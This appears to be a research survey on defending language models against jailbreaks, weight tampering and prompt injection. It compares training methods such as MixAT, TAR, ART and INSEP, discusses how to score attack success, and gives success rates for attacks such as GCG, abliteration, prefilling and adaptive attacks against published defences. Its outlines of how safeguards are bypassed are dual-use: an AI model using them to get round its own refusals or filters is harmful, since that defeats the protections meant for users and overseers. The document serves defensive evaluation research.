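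MixAT adds a continuous attack to a reworded request. *MIXAT* compares it with a variant, DualAT, that uses the two attacks separately, so each training batch contains either rewordings or continuous attacks on plain requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. To show whether the model refuses too much, the last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark that it answered.

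| Model and training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DualAT | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B, DualAT | 10 | 7.5 | 25 | 20 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 40.0 |

Stacking the attacks gave better protection against all three rewording attacks, and the models also answered more harmless requests. It did not improve protection against GCG, which succeeded on one more request against each stacked version. So a better combination of the attacks a developer already has may not make up for a missing one.

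A developer who patches a finished defence by training on the new attack alone could easily reopen an old gap. Jiang and Singh took an image classifier that already resisted per-value attacks and trained it further on only L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. After one pass through the data, it had lost much of its resistance to per-value attacks. Their method, RAMP, adds a loss for images that the model still labels correctly under the old attack, which pulls its output under the new attack towards its output under the old one. After one pass, RAMP had kept 28% more robustness to the full set of attacks than training on L1 attacks alone.

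### When two attacks pull in opposite directions

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist two particular attacks at once, however the developer combines them in training. Each example in their data has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, d$$

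The strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. Each weak feature $x_i$ is random noise shifted very slightly towards the label, by an amount $\eta$ that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose $p_0$ is 95%, and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. One weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 for one label and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

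An attacker who may change every value by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move the average sum of the weak features from 300 to −300, so that they point to the wrong label, but can only lower the strong feature from 1 to 0.94. An attacker whose changes may instead add up to 2 can just flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist the first attack, but on the weak features to resist the second.

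Combining the two kinds of feature more cleverly doesn't help. Suppose the first attacker reverses the weak features in examples labelled +1. The strong feature is still +1 in 95% of them, but the weak features now lean towards −1. Then suppose the second attacker flips the strong feature in examples labelled −1. The strong feature becomes +1 in 95% of these too, and the weak features already lean towards −1. The two groups now look the same but have opposite labels, so a classifier's error rates on them must add up to at least 1. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

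The theorem assumes attackers with limits of these sizes, and real images have many more features than the simple data it describes. Tramèr and Boneh say that such simple distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They also proved a similar result for per-value changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

In their experiments, they found a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on per-value attacks alone labelled 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between per-value and L1 changes for each image. Training on the worse of the two attacks raised the second figure to 61.1%. The best they could have hoped for was 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested only on L1 attacks. Adding the missing attack therefore closed most of the gap, leaving about five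 points that might be achievable, judging by the two specialist networks.

Results on handwritten digits were much worse. Networks trained on per-value, L1 and L2 attacks together reached only about 50% accuracy when the attacker could use any of the three. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this partly to gradient masking, which affected the L1 and L2 attacks, though they do not say how much accuracy was lost to it. Most pixels in these images are zero, and the network learned to ignore any brightness below the per-value limit, which does defend against per-value attacks. L1 and L2 attacks can push a few pixels above that limit, but the gradient is zero until they do. Gradient-based attacks therefore had no gradient to follow, but attacks that needed no gradients broke the network.

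Later work improved on the 50%. With the same limits on the changes, Maini and colleagues reached 58.4% on the digits, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method in their tests. On CIFAR-10 they raised accuracy under all three attack types from 40.6% to 47.0%. Jiang and Singh later reported up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning networks that were already robust, and 44.6% for a smaller network trained from scratch. Their figures are hard to compare with the others because the networks and test attacks differ. Even so, some of the apparent conflict between attacks came from the training method.

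Training on two attacks also doesn't guarantee resistance to a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh scaled down a rotation and a per-value change and applied both to the same image. Accuracy fell from 83.8%, when the attacker had to choose one or the other, to 62.6% on the digits, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing per-value and L1 changes reduced accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### The bill for language models

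Adding GCG to MixAT costs little in dollars but a lot compared with the rest of the training. The table gives the figures from *MIXAT* for one H200 GPU, or two for the Qwen model.

| Model | Training | Time | Estimated cost | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 2h05 | $10.6 | 74.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT with GCG | 16h00 | $80.2 | 56.4% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 1h40 | $8.3 | 40.0% |
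| Llama3-8B | MixAT with GCG | 12h50 | $64.2 | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 3h00 | $30.2 | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 24h15 | $242.7 | 46.8% |

Time and cost both rose about eightfold, even though GCG made up only a tenth of the mixture. A few hundred dollars would not stop anyone from including GCG, but an eightfold increase would matter more to a company training a much larger model, or to a developer who wants to add several equally slow attacks.

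The effect on harmless requests is less clear. After GCG was added to training, Zephyr answered 44 fewer of the 250 requests, while Llama3-8B answered 19 more and Qwen 16 more. With one run of each kind per model, the drop on Zephyr could easily be due to variation between runs. MixAT itself reduces answers to harmless requests much more consistently. All three models answered at least 98% of them when undefended, but default MixAT made two of the models refuse more than half, even without GCG. Adding GCG changed accuracy on general-knowledge questions by less than one percentage point.

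TAR, the defence against weight tampering, reduces general ability. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to build safeguards for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, accuracy on questions outside the restricted subject fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, from roughly 68% to 57%. A version of TAR that protects refusals lowered the score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. These losses come from the whole defence and would remain if the developer dropped any one attack from the mixture. Ordinary users can still fine-tune the protected models, and training on economics texts raised one model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%. But users must keep restricted material out of their data, because training on it can badly damage the model.

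### Go programs and the next attack

Repairing one gap is a lasting solution only if attackers can't soon find another. The longest test of this comes from the board game Go, where programs play far better than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Their adversaries are programs that learn by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and can query its network but not see its weights. An earlier adversary had won 97% of its games by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. That adversary otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

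KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries. The developer added positions from two of these to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary. They also ran nine rounds of their own, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The table shows how often new adversaries won. The search column gives the number of search steps KataGo could take before each move, and 64 is already enough for superhuman play.

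| KataGo version | New adversary's method | KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after training on both methods above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately from the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

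In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time and kept its resistance to the earlier ones. But every adversary in those rounds found another version of the ring attack. The versions differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, and a human player would find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to beat each version without learning to defend against ring attacks in general. A developer who counted "ring attacks" as one family could therefore mark it as covered while KataGo was still vulnerable to new versions.

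Switching to a different kind of network did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and a ring adversary beat it in 78% of games.

### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

Open-weight language models have had a similar problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefilling, two attacks that need no fine-tuning. SEAM is a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal signal that triggers refusals, and prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

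On a set of harmful requests called BeaverTails, abliteration raised the success rate against a SEAM-protected Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 73%. Against TAR the rate rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for abliteration of the ordinary model. TAR's training had therefore carried over to abliteration to some extent, but the model's general-knowledge score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. In these figures, a request counts as broken if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With ten versions chosen in advance, abliteration still succeeded on 70% of requests against SEAM and 15% against TAR.

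Whether abliteration counts as an omitted attack is debatable. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only fine-tuning, but abliteration requires the same access to the weights and takes little effort, so anyone releasing a model's weights would have to expect both.

Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the edit at each training step and adjusts the original weights so that the edited model is less likely to produce harmful text. They tested ART with and without TAR on the same Llama model. The table gives success rates on BeaverTails.

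| Training | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against abliteration but did nothing on its own against fine-tuning. With TAR added, the model resisted both attacks better than the undefended one, though both attacks were still far from failing. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments, abliteration's success rate against TAR was 26% in the earlier test and 83% in this one, so the exact figures depend heavily on the setup.

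On a smaller model, Gemma3-1B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. When Kuo and colleagues added ART to TAR, that refusal rate fell from 13.5% to 5%. As with GCG and MixAT, the same repair increased refusals of harmless requests in one model and reduced them in another.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defends against abliteration differently from ART. Abliteration finds and removes the difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. ART trains the model to keep refusing after that difference is removed, while INSEP shrinks the difference so that the attacker has little to find. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models, using prefilling and four abliteration-type attacks. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, INSEP averaged 0.083, ART 0.352 and the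 undefended models 0.499. They tested ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues had also proposed adding it to other defences. INSEP did little damage to ordinary use on Qwen2.5-7B, where general knowledge was unchanged and refusals of harmless requests rose from about 5% to 6%.

Brugere and colleagues also retrained INSEP without the part of its training that deals with prefilling. Harm under prefilling rose only from 0.022 to 0.062, while harm under standard abliteration rose from 0.052 to 0.270. These are averages over three training runs that varied a good deal, but they suggest that omitting one attack from training can weaken a model's resistance to a different attack more than its resistance to the omitted one.

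The original version of INSEP protects the model's internal activity at one position in the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search five positions on a small Llama model, the worst-case harm reached 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced it to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. They did not test fine-tuning attacks or attackers who re-optimise the edit against the defended model. They describe INSEP as making attacks harder rather than impossible.

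### Whether patching is worth it

The best argument for patching is that it makes attacks require more compute. After nine rounds of training, KataGo still lost most games to the separately trained ring adversary at 512 steps of search. But when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, that adversary won only 4% of games, even after 1,401 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unpatched program at that level. Defending against a known, fixed attack also took little compute compared with finding a new one, which helps because many attackers will probably copy a published method before they try to invent their own. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

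To build such a collection, though, the defender must first find the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. An attacker needs only one attack that works. The last ring adversary beat the program with 26% of the computing used to train KataGo, including its original training, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, so attackers have far fewer options than they do against language models. Even so, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance currently favours attackers.

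The case for patching is therefore much stronger when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can watch for new attacks, retrain the model and replace the old version for everyone at once. A developer who releases the weights has to find the important attacks before release. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a released model, so a copy with a broken defence stays vulnerable for good.

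## Reading the scores: averages, single attacks and the union

A developer who has added a missing attack to the training mixture needs a score that shows whether the addition worked. The full results are a grid with a row for each test case and a column for each attack, but testers usually publish only a summary. Readers of some summaries can't tell that one attack still gets through.

### Three scores and their bounds

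Suppose the suite runs $m$ attacks on each of $n$ test cases. Let $z_{ik}$ be 1 if attack $k$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 if it fails, so that the ASR of attack $k$ is $s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{ik}$. The mean $A$, the maximum $M$ and the union success rate $U$ are

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} s_k, \qquad M = \max_k s_k, \qquad U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_k z_{ik}$$

The union always lies within these bounds:

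$$M \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_k s_k\Big)$$

To prove this, take any case $i$ and any attack $j$. The largest entry in a row is at least as big as any one entry, and no bigger than the sum of them all, since no entry is negative:

$$z_{ij} \;\le\; \max_k z_{ik} \;\le\; \sum_k z_{ik}$$

Averaging over the cases gives $s_j \le U \le \sum_k s_k$. The left-hand inequality holds for every attack, including the strongest, so $M \le U$. $U$ is a share of the cases, so it can't exceed 1.

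The union equals the highest single-attack success rate when the strongest attack breaks every case that any other attack breaks, and it equals the sum of the success rates when no two attacks break the same case. Testers can't work out the union from the separate success rates alone, so they have to keep each attack's result on each case.

The two Zephyr-7B models in *MIXAT* show how differently the scores can behave. These figures cover the plain request and six attacks.

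| Score | Trained without GCG | Trained with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Maximum | 12.5% (GCG) | 5% (PAIR) |
| Union | 15% | 7.5% |
| Sum of the seven rates | 17.5% | 15% |

The union is half as large for the model trained with GCG as for the one trained without it, but the mean is almost the same, because the mean depends on the number of successes and the union on the number of requests broken at least once. Against the model trained without GCG, the tests succeeded seven times, five of them with GCG, and broke six of the 40 requests. Against the model trained with GCG, they succeeded six times but broke only three requests, because several tests succeeded on the same ones.

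Suppose the testers had also left GCG out of the evaluation suite. The union for the model trained without GCG would drop from 15% to 5%, all of it from human-written jailbreaks. For the model trained with GCG, the union would be 5% or 7.5%, depending on whether GCG's one success was on a request that also succeeded in another test. The mean would be 0.8% for the model trained without GCG and 2.1% for the model trained with it. The model trained without GCG would look as good as the other, or better, on all three scores.

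Including or omitting even one attack can change the headline figure. *MIXAT* reports a union of 12.5% for the default Zephyr model in its text, apparently without human-written jailbreaks, and 15% in its table, which includes them.

The mean can also mislead because adding weak attacks lowers it. Seven more attacks that never worked would halve the default model's mean to 1.25% and leave its maximum and union unchanged. Adding attacks can't lower the union but can raise it, so a union over seven tests is not comparable with a union over twenty.

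*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends publishing the best, mean and union rates together, even for versions of a single attack. The paper tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on 17% of 100 requests and the mean rate was 2.69%, but the union, the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded, was 43%. From the best and mean rates alone, a defender could have worked out only that the union was between 17% and about 97%. Some of the increase from 17% to 43% may come simply from trying 36 times.

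### AutoAttack and the worst case for each image

Researchers studying image classifiers adopted a union score earlier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and try to raise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

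The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 networks, by Mądry and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020). Each figure is the percentage of images that the network still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Network | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
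| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the four attacks give similar accuracies, and combining them lowers accuracy only a little further. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB never succeeded, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The average over the four attacks would be 43%, more than twice the accuracy against all four combined. On Pang and colleagues' network, PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 89%, while the other version of PGD reduced it to zero. A tester who ran only the first version would have thought this network nearly invulnerable.

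Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

AutoAttack's four attacks all search the same set of allowed changes, such as those within a per-value limit. It is therefore a good check for a weak search or masked gradients, but running it with a per-value limit would not show that a developer had left bent or recoloured images out of training.

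### MultiRobustBench and the specialist comparison

A low score under one attack can mean that the developer omitted it, or that nobody knows how to resist it. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, separate these possibilities by comparing the defended model with a specialist, a network trained on exactly the attack in question. Their competitiveness ratio for model $h$ under attack $P$ is

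$$\mathrm{CR}(h, P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h, P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the model's accuracy under the attack and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best achievable accuracy, which they estimate from the specialist. They then report the average ratio over all attacks and the lowest one.

Here is an invented example of a model trained on per-value attacks.

| Attack | Specialist's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Ratio |
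|---|---|---|---|
| Per-value change | 50% | 45% | 90 |
| L2 change | 60% | 48% | 80 |
| Very large L2 change | 10% | 8% | 80 |
| Bending | 48% | 12% | 25 |

The model's accuracy is lowest on the very large L2 change, but even a specialist gets only 10% there, so adding that attack to the training mixture would gain about two points. The ratio is lowest for bending, at 25 compared with an average of about 69, and training on bending could gain about 36 points.

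Dai and colleagues also measure how abruptly robustness drops between attacks of similar difficulty. Let $s(P)$ be the difficulty of attack $P$, which they take to be the specialist's error rate. The stability constant is

$$L_\alpha(h) = \max_{\substack{P_1 \in K_{\text{train}},\; P_2 \in K \\ 0 < |s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1) - \mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

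with $K_{\text{train}}$ for the attacks the developer knew about, $K$ for all the attacks in the suite, and $\alpha$ set to 3 percentage points. In the example, the specialists' error rates are 50% for per-value changes and 52% for bending, so the two attacks are about equally hard. The model's accuracy falls from 45% to 12% between them, which gives a constant of 33/2 = 16.5. Lower is better. The constant needs careful reading, because two attacks of almost identical difficulty make the denominator tiny, and a little noise in a specialist's score can then change the result a lot.

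MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30, so at least one attack in the suite almost destroyed each model's accuracy. Training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst case, and Dai and colleagues traced the fall to attacks that bend the picture. A developer who tuned the training by the average score would have made that weakness worse without noticing.

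The worst-case ratio is still a maximum over single attacks, not a union, which would count every image on which at least one attack succeeds. An attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as well as the strongest single attack, and often better.

### What forty requests can show

With only 40 requests, the difference between two models can rest on very few of them. On Zephyr, GCG's successes fell from five to one when GCG was added to the training. Under Fisher's exact test, the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally vulnerable is about 0.20, so the evidence of a difference is weak. For Llama3-8B, where successes fell from nine to one, the chance is about 0.014.

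Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as if they came from different requests. But both models faced the same 40 requests, and some requests break a model more easily than others, however it was trained. McNemar's test, which is a paired test, removes that variation by using only the requests on which the models differ. It counts those that only the first model failed on, $b$, and those that only the second failed on, $c$. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these requests would be equally likely to count towards $b$ or $c$.

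For each pair of models, the published rates don't show whether the request that GCG still broke after the repair was one it had broken before or a new one.

| Model | Overlap | $b$ | $c$ | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Among the earlier five | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Zephyr-7B | New | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Llama3-8B | Among the earlier nine | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Llama3-8B | New | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |

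Pairing would not make the Zephyr result convincing, but it could noticeably strengthen the Llama one. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, uses McNemar's test for this reason. Over 1,050 paired attack tasks, the two versions gave different outcomes on 396, and 385 of those favoured the defence, a split that chance is very unlikely to explain.

Testers who run many comparisons also need a stricter threshold for significance, since at least one comparison is likely to show a large difference by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models in 45 pairs and lowers its threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011. Someone who searched *MIXAT*'s seven tests for the biggest change would need a threshold of about 0.007. The ordinary threshold of 0.05 is reasonable for GCG, because GCG was the attack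 added to the training and so the obvious one to check.

An attack that scores zero may still succeed sometimes. If its true success rate is $p$, it fails on all 40 independent requests with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. That probability is 2.5% when $p$ is 8.8%, so a score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%.

In *MIXAT*, the plain request, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN all scored zero against the default Zephyr model on the usual 40 requests, and so did their union. When the researchers ran the same five tests on 240 requests, the union rose to 6.7%, or 16 requests. The undefended model scored 100% on both sets. Forty requests were enough to show that the defence worked far better than none, but too few to show that these attacks had stopped working.

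Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a test needs if a model must pass without any failures. With 299 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. Detecting rarer failures with the same confidence takes many more prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely for a model that fails once in 2,000 prompts as for one that fails once in 1,000. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so trying seven attacks on the same 40 requests is not equivalent to testing 280 separate requests.

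### Different runs, different weaknesses

Testing more requests does not reduce the randomness in the attacks or the training. *MIXAT* ran five of its attacks three times against a Zephyr model trained on continuous attacks alone, and the union was 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. The default MixAT model varied much less, with unions of 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. Models with middling robustness seem to be the hardest to score, since a little luck in the search can change the result for many requests.

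Repeating the training can also change how often each attack succeeds. Three MixAT runs with different seeds all had a union of 12.5%, but in one run GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests and PAIR on none, while in another each succeeded on 7.5%. GCG was clearly the main weakness only in the first of these two runs.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of variation on a much larger scale in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 collections of data, with three random seeds for each collection, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time. They gave the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 replies to each prompt from each model, and compared how often each prompt worked.

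| What differs between two models | Average correlation between prompts' success rates |
|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 |
| Seed of the pretraining | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data | 0.779 |

Two models with the same pretraining break on nearly the same prompts, but models pretrained separately do not, even when they share the same data. Changing the data as well makes little further difference. The best of 91 jailbreak templates remained the best in 67% of pairs after a new safety-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, a separately pretrained model reversed their order about a quarter of the time.

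This is a reason to trust with-and-without comparisons such as MixAT's, in which both versions start from the same pretrained model, but less of a reason to assume that the result holds for another model. If GCG is the main weakness of one Llama model, a developer with a different base model should expect to have to test again. Chang and colleagues used small models with ordinary safety training and a fixed set of prompts, so adversarially trained models under a live search could vary more or less than these did.

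### Unequal numbers of attempts

An attack that gets more tries has more chances to succeed. If each try works independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that gave one attack many more tries than another. One method, which only varies how the model samples its replies, had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, but it drew 392 replies to each request while GCG drew one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies turned up, and got at least one reply judged a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single reply,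 and below 60% for many elaborate jailbreaks on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but there is little reason to call a jailbreak an advance if it can't beat repeating the plain request.

Two attacks with the same average can also respond differently to repetition. Suppose one always succeeds on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of success on each try at any request. Both score 10% with one try. If a request counts as broken when any of 50 tries succeeds, the first still scores 10% and the second scores 99.5%. *MIXAT* found a milder version of this on its defended Llama3-8B. Making the model's replies more random hardly changed GCG's average success rate, but it raised the chance that at least one of ten replies would be harmful.

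The number of tries each attack gets can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with DeepInception, which wraps it in a fictional scene. On the open model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception got one. When both could draw at most five replies, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

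Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving each attack the same number of replies, though this doesn't equalise the computing, since GCG calculates gradients and PAIR runs a second language model. A plot of success against computing used would be fairer than any single budget. When two defences are compared, each attack needs the same budget against both. Different attacks can have different budgets, but then the one with the highest success rate may not be the strongest.

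This problem is worse for the union, because every added attack also adds tries. Testers could check whether a suite's variety matters by spending its whole budget on the strongest attack alone and seeing how close the result comes to the union.

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and a suite produces 70 replies per request, a model that never misbehaves would get a union score of about 51%. Judges can have much higher error rates than that. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages, a check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, but a language model that assessed the answers counted only 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes on Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. Testers who report a union should therefore have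 people check the replies that decided it.

### When a weighted average is better

The union describes an attacker who has every attack in the suite and will try them all. Many real attackers are not like this. If a company wants to predict how many harmful answers its chatbot will give next month, it should weight each attack by how often people use it:

$$W = \sum_k q_k\, s_k$$

Here $q_k$ is attack $k$'s share of all the attacks the company expects, and the shares add up to one. Dai and colleagues include this as a possible goal for a defence, provided the developer knows the frequencies.

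Suppose that 60% of attacks on a chatbot are plain requests, 39% are human-written jailbreaks and 1% use GCG. With the Zephyr success rates, the model trained without GCG would give harmful answers to about 2.1% of attacks and the model trained with GCG to 2.5%. That difference is too small to mean anything with 40 test requests, but the example shows that training on GCG might not reduce the chatbot's overall rate of harmful answers. The union success rate would still be half as high for the model trained with GCG.

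The weights have to come from real use, such as logs of past attacks. The plain mean weights every attack in the suite equally, which is right only if attackers use them all equally often, and they hardly ever do. The requests need to be chosen and weighted just as carefully. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a threat model should state which harmful goals matter and how common they are, and they found that a published set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A company might also give more weight to requests whose answers could do more damage.

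A weighted average is only accurate while attackers don't respond to the defence. If attackers learned that GCG works, and half of all attacks used it while the rest kept their relative proportions, the rate for the model trained without GCG would rise from 2.1% to about 7.3%. The repaired model's rate would stay at 2.5%. If everyone switched to the strongest attack, $W$ would equal the maximum. If they also tried the other attacks whenever that one failed, the share of requests they broke would be the union. A company running a public chatbot might reasonably use the weighted average to forecast next month's incidents, but it should use the union to decide whether a determined attacker could get through.

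## Choosing the attacks for an evaluation

A union success rate covers only the attacks that testers run. If a developer leaves the same attack out of both the training mixture and the evaluation suite, the defence can be highly vulnerable to that attack without the results showing it. Without GCG in the suite, for example, Zephyr with default MixAT would have looked at least as robust as the version trained on GCG.

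Adding attacks can't lower the union, so the published figure is a lower bound on the union over every attack the threat model allows. The true figure may be far higher, and readers can't tell how much higher from the results on the suite.

### How the same attack goes missing twice

The same team often chooses both the training attacks and the test attacks, and people who didn't think of an attack for training are unlikely to think of it for testing. Tamirisa and colleagues kept adding test attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR, but their suite could still contain only attacks they knew about. Defences tend to do worse when outside teams test them. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while tests by other teams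 found that state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred.

A team may also take both sets from a standard benchmark, whose prompts worked against some earlier model when they were collected. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes reusing such fixed sets as common practice, with examples that include evaluations by Meta's Llama team and xAI. Researchers can keep using the same attacks for years. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Most papers tested between one and five attacks, and the five most popular attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. A developer who copies the usual list will miss the same recent attacks as everyone else, so a comparison with rival defences won't reveal the omission.

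Teams tend to leave attacks that need a lot of compute out of both training and testing. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG queries the target model about 256,000 times to produce one short suffix. A team without the compute to train against an attack may also skip it in testing, or run a shortened version and record the attack as covered.

### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

A team that avoided all these mistakes and ran every published attack would still be testing attacks tuned for other models. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead attacked 12 published defences with known kinds of search, which they tuned to each defence and ran with plenty of computing power. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

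| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful internal activity | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Succeeded in every case tried |
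| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect malicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
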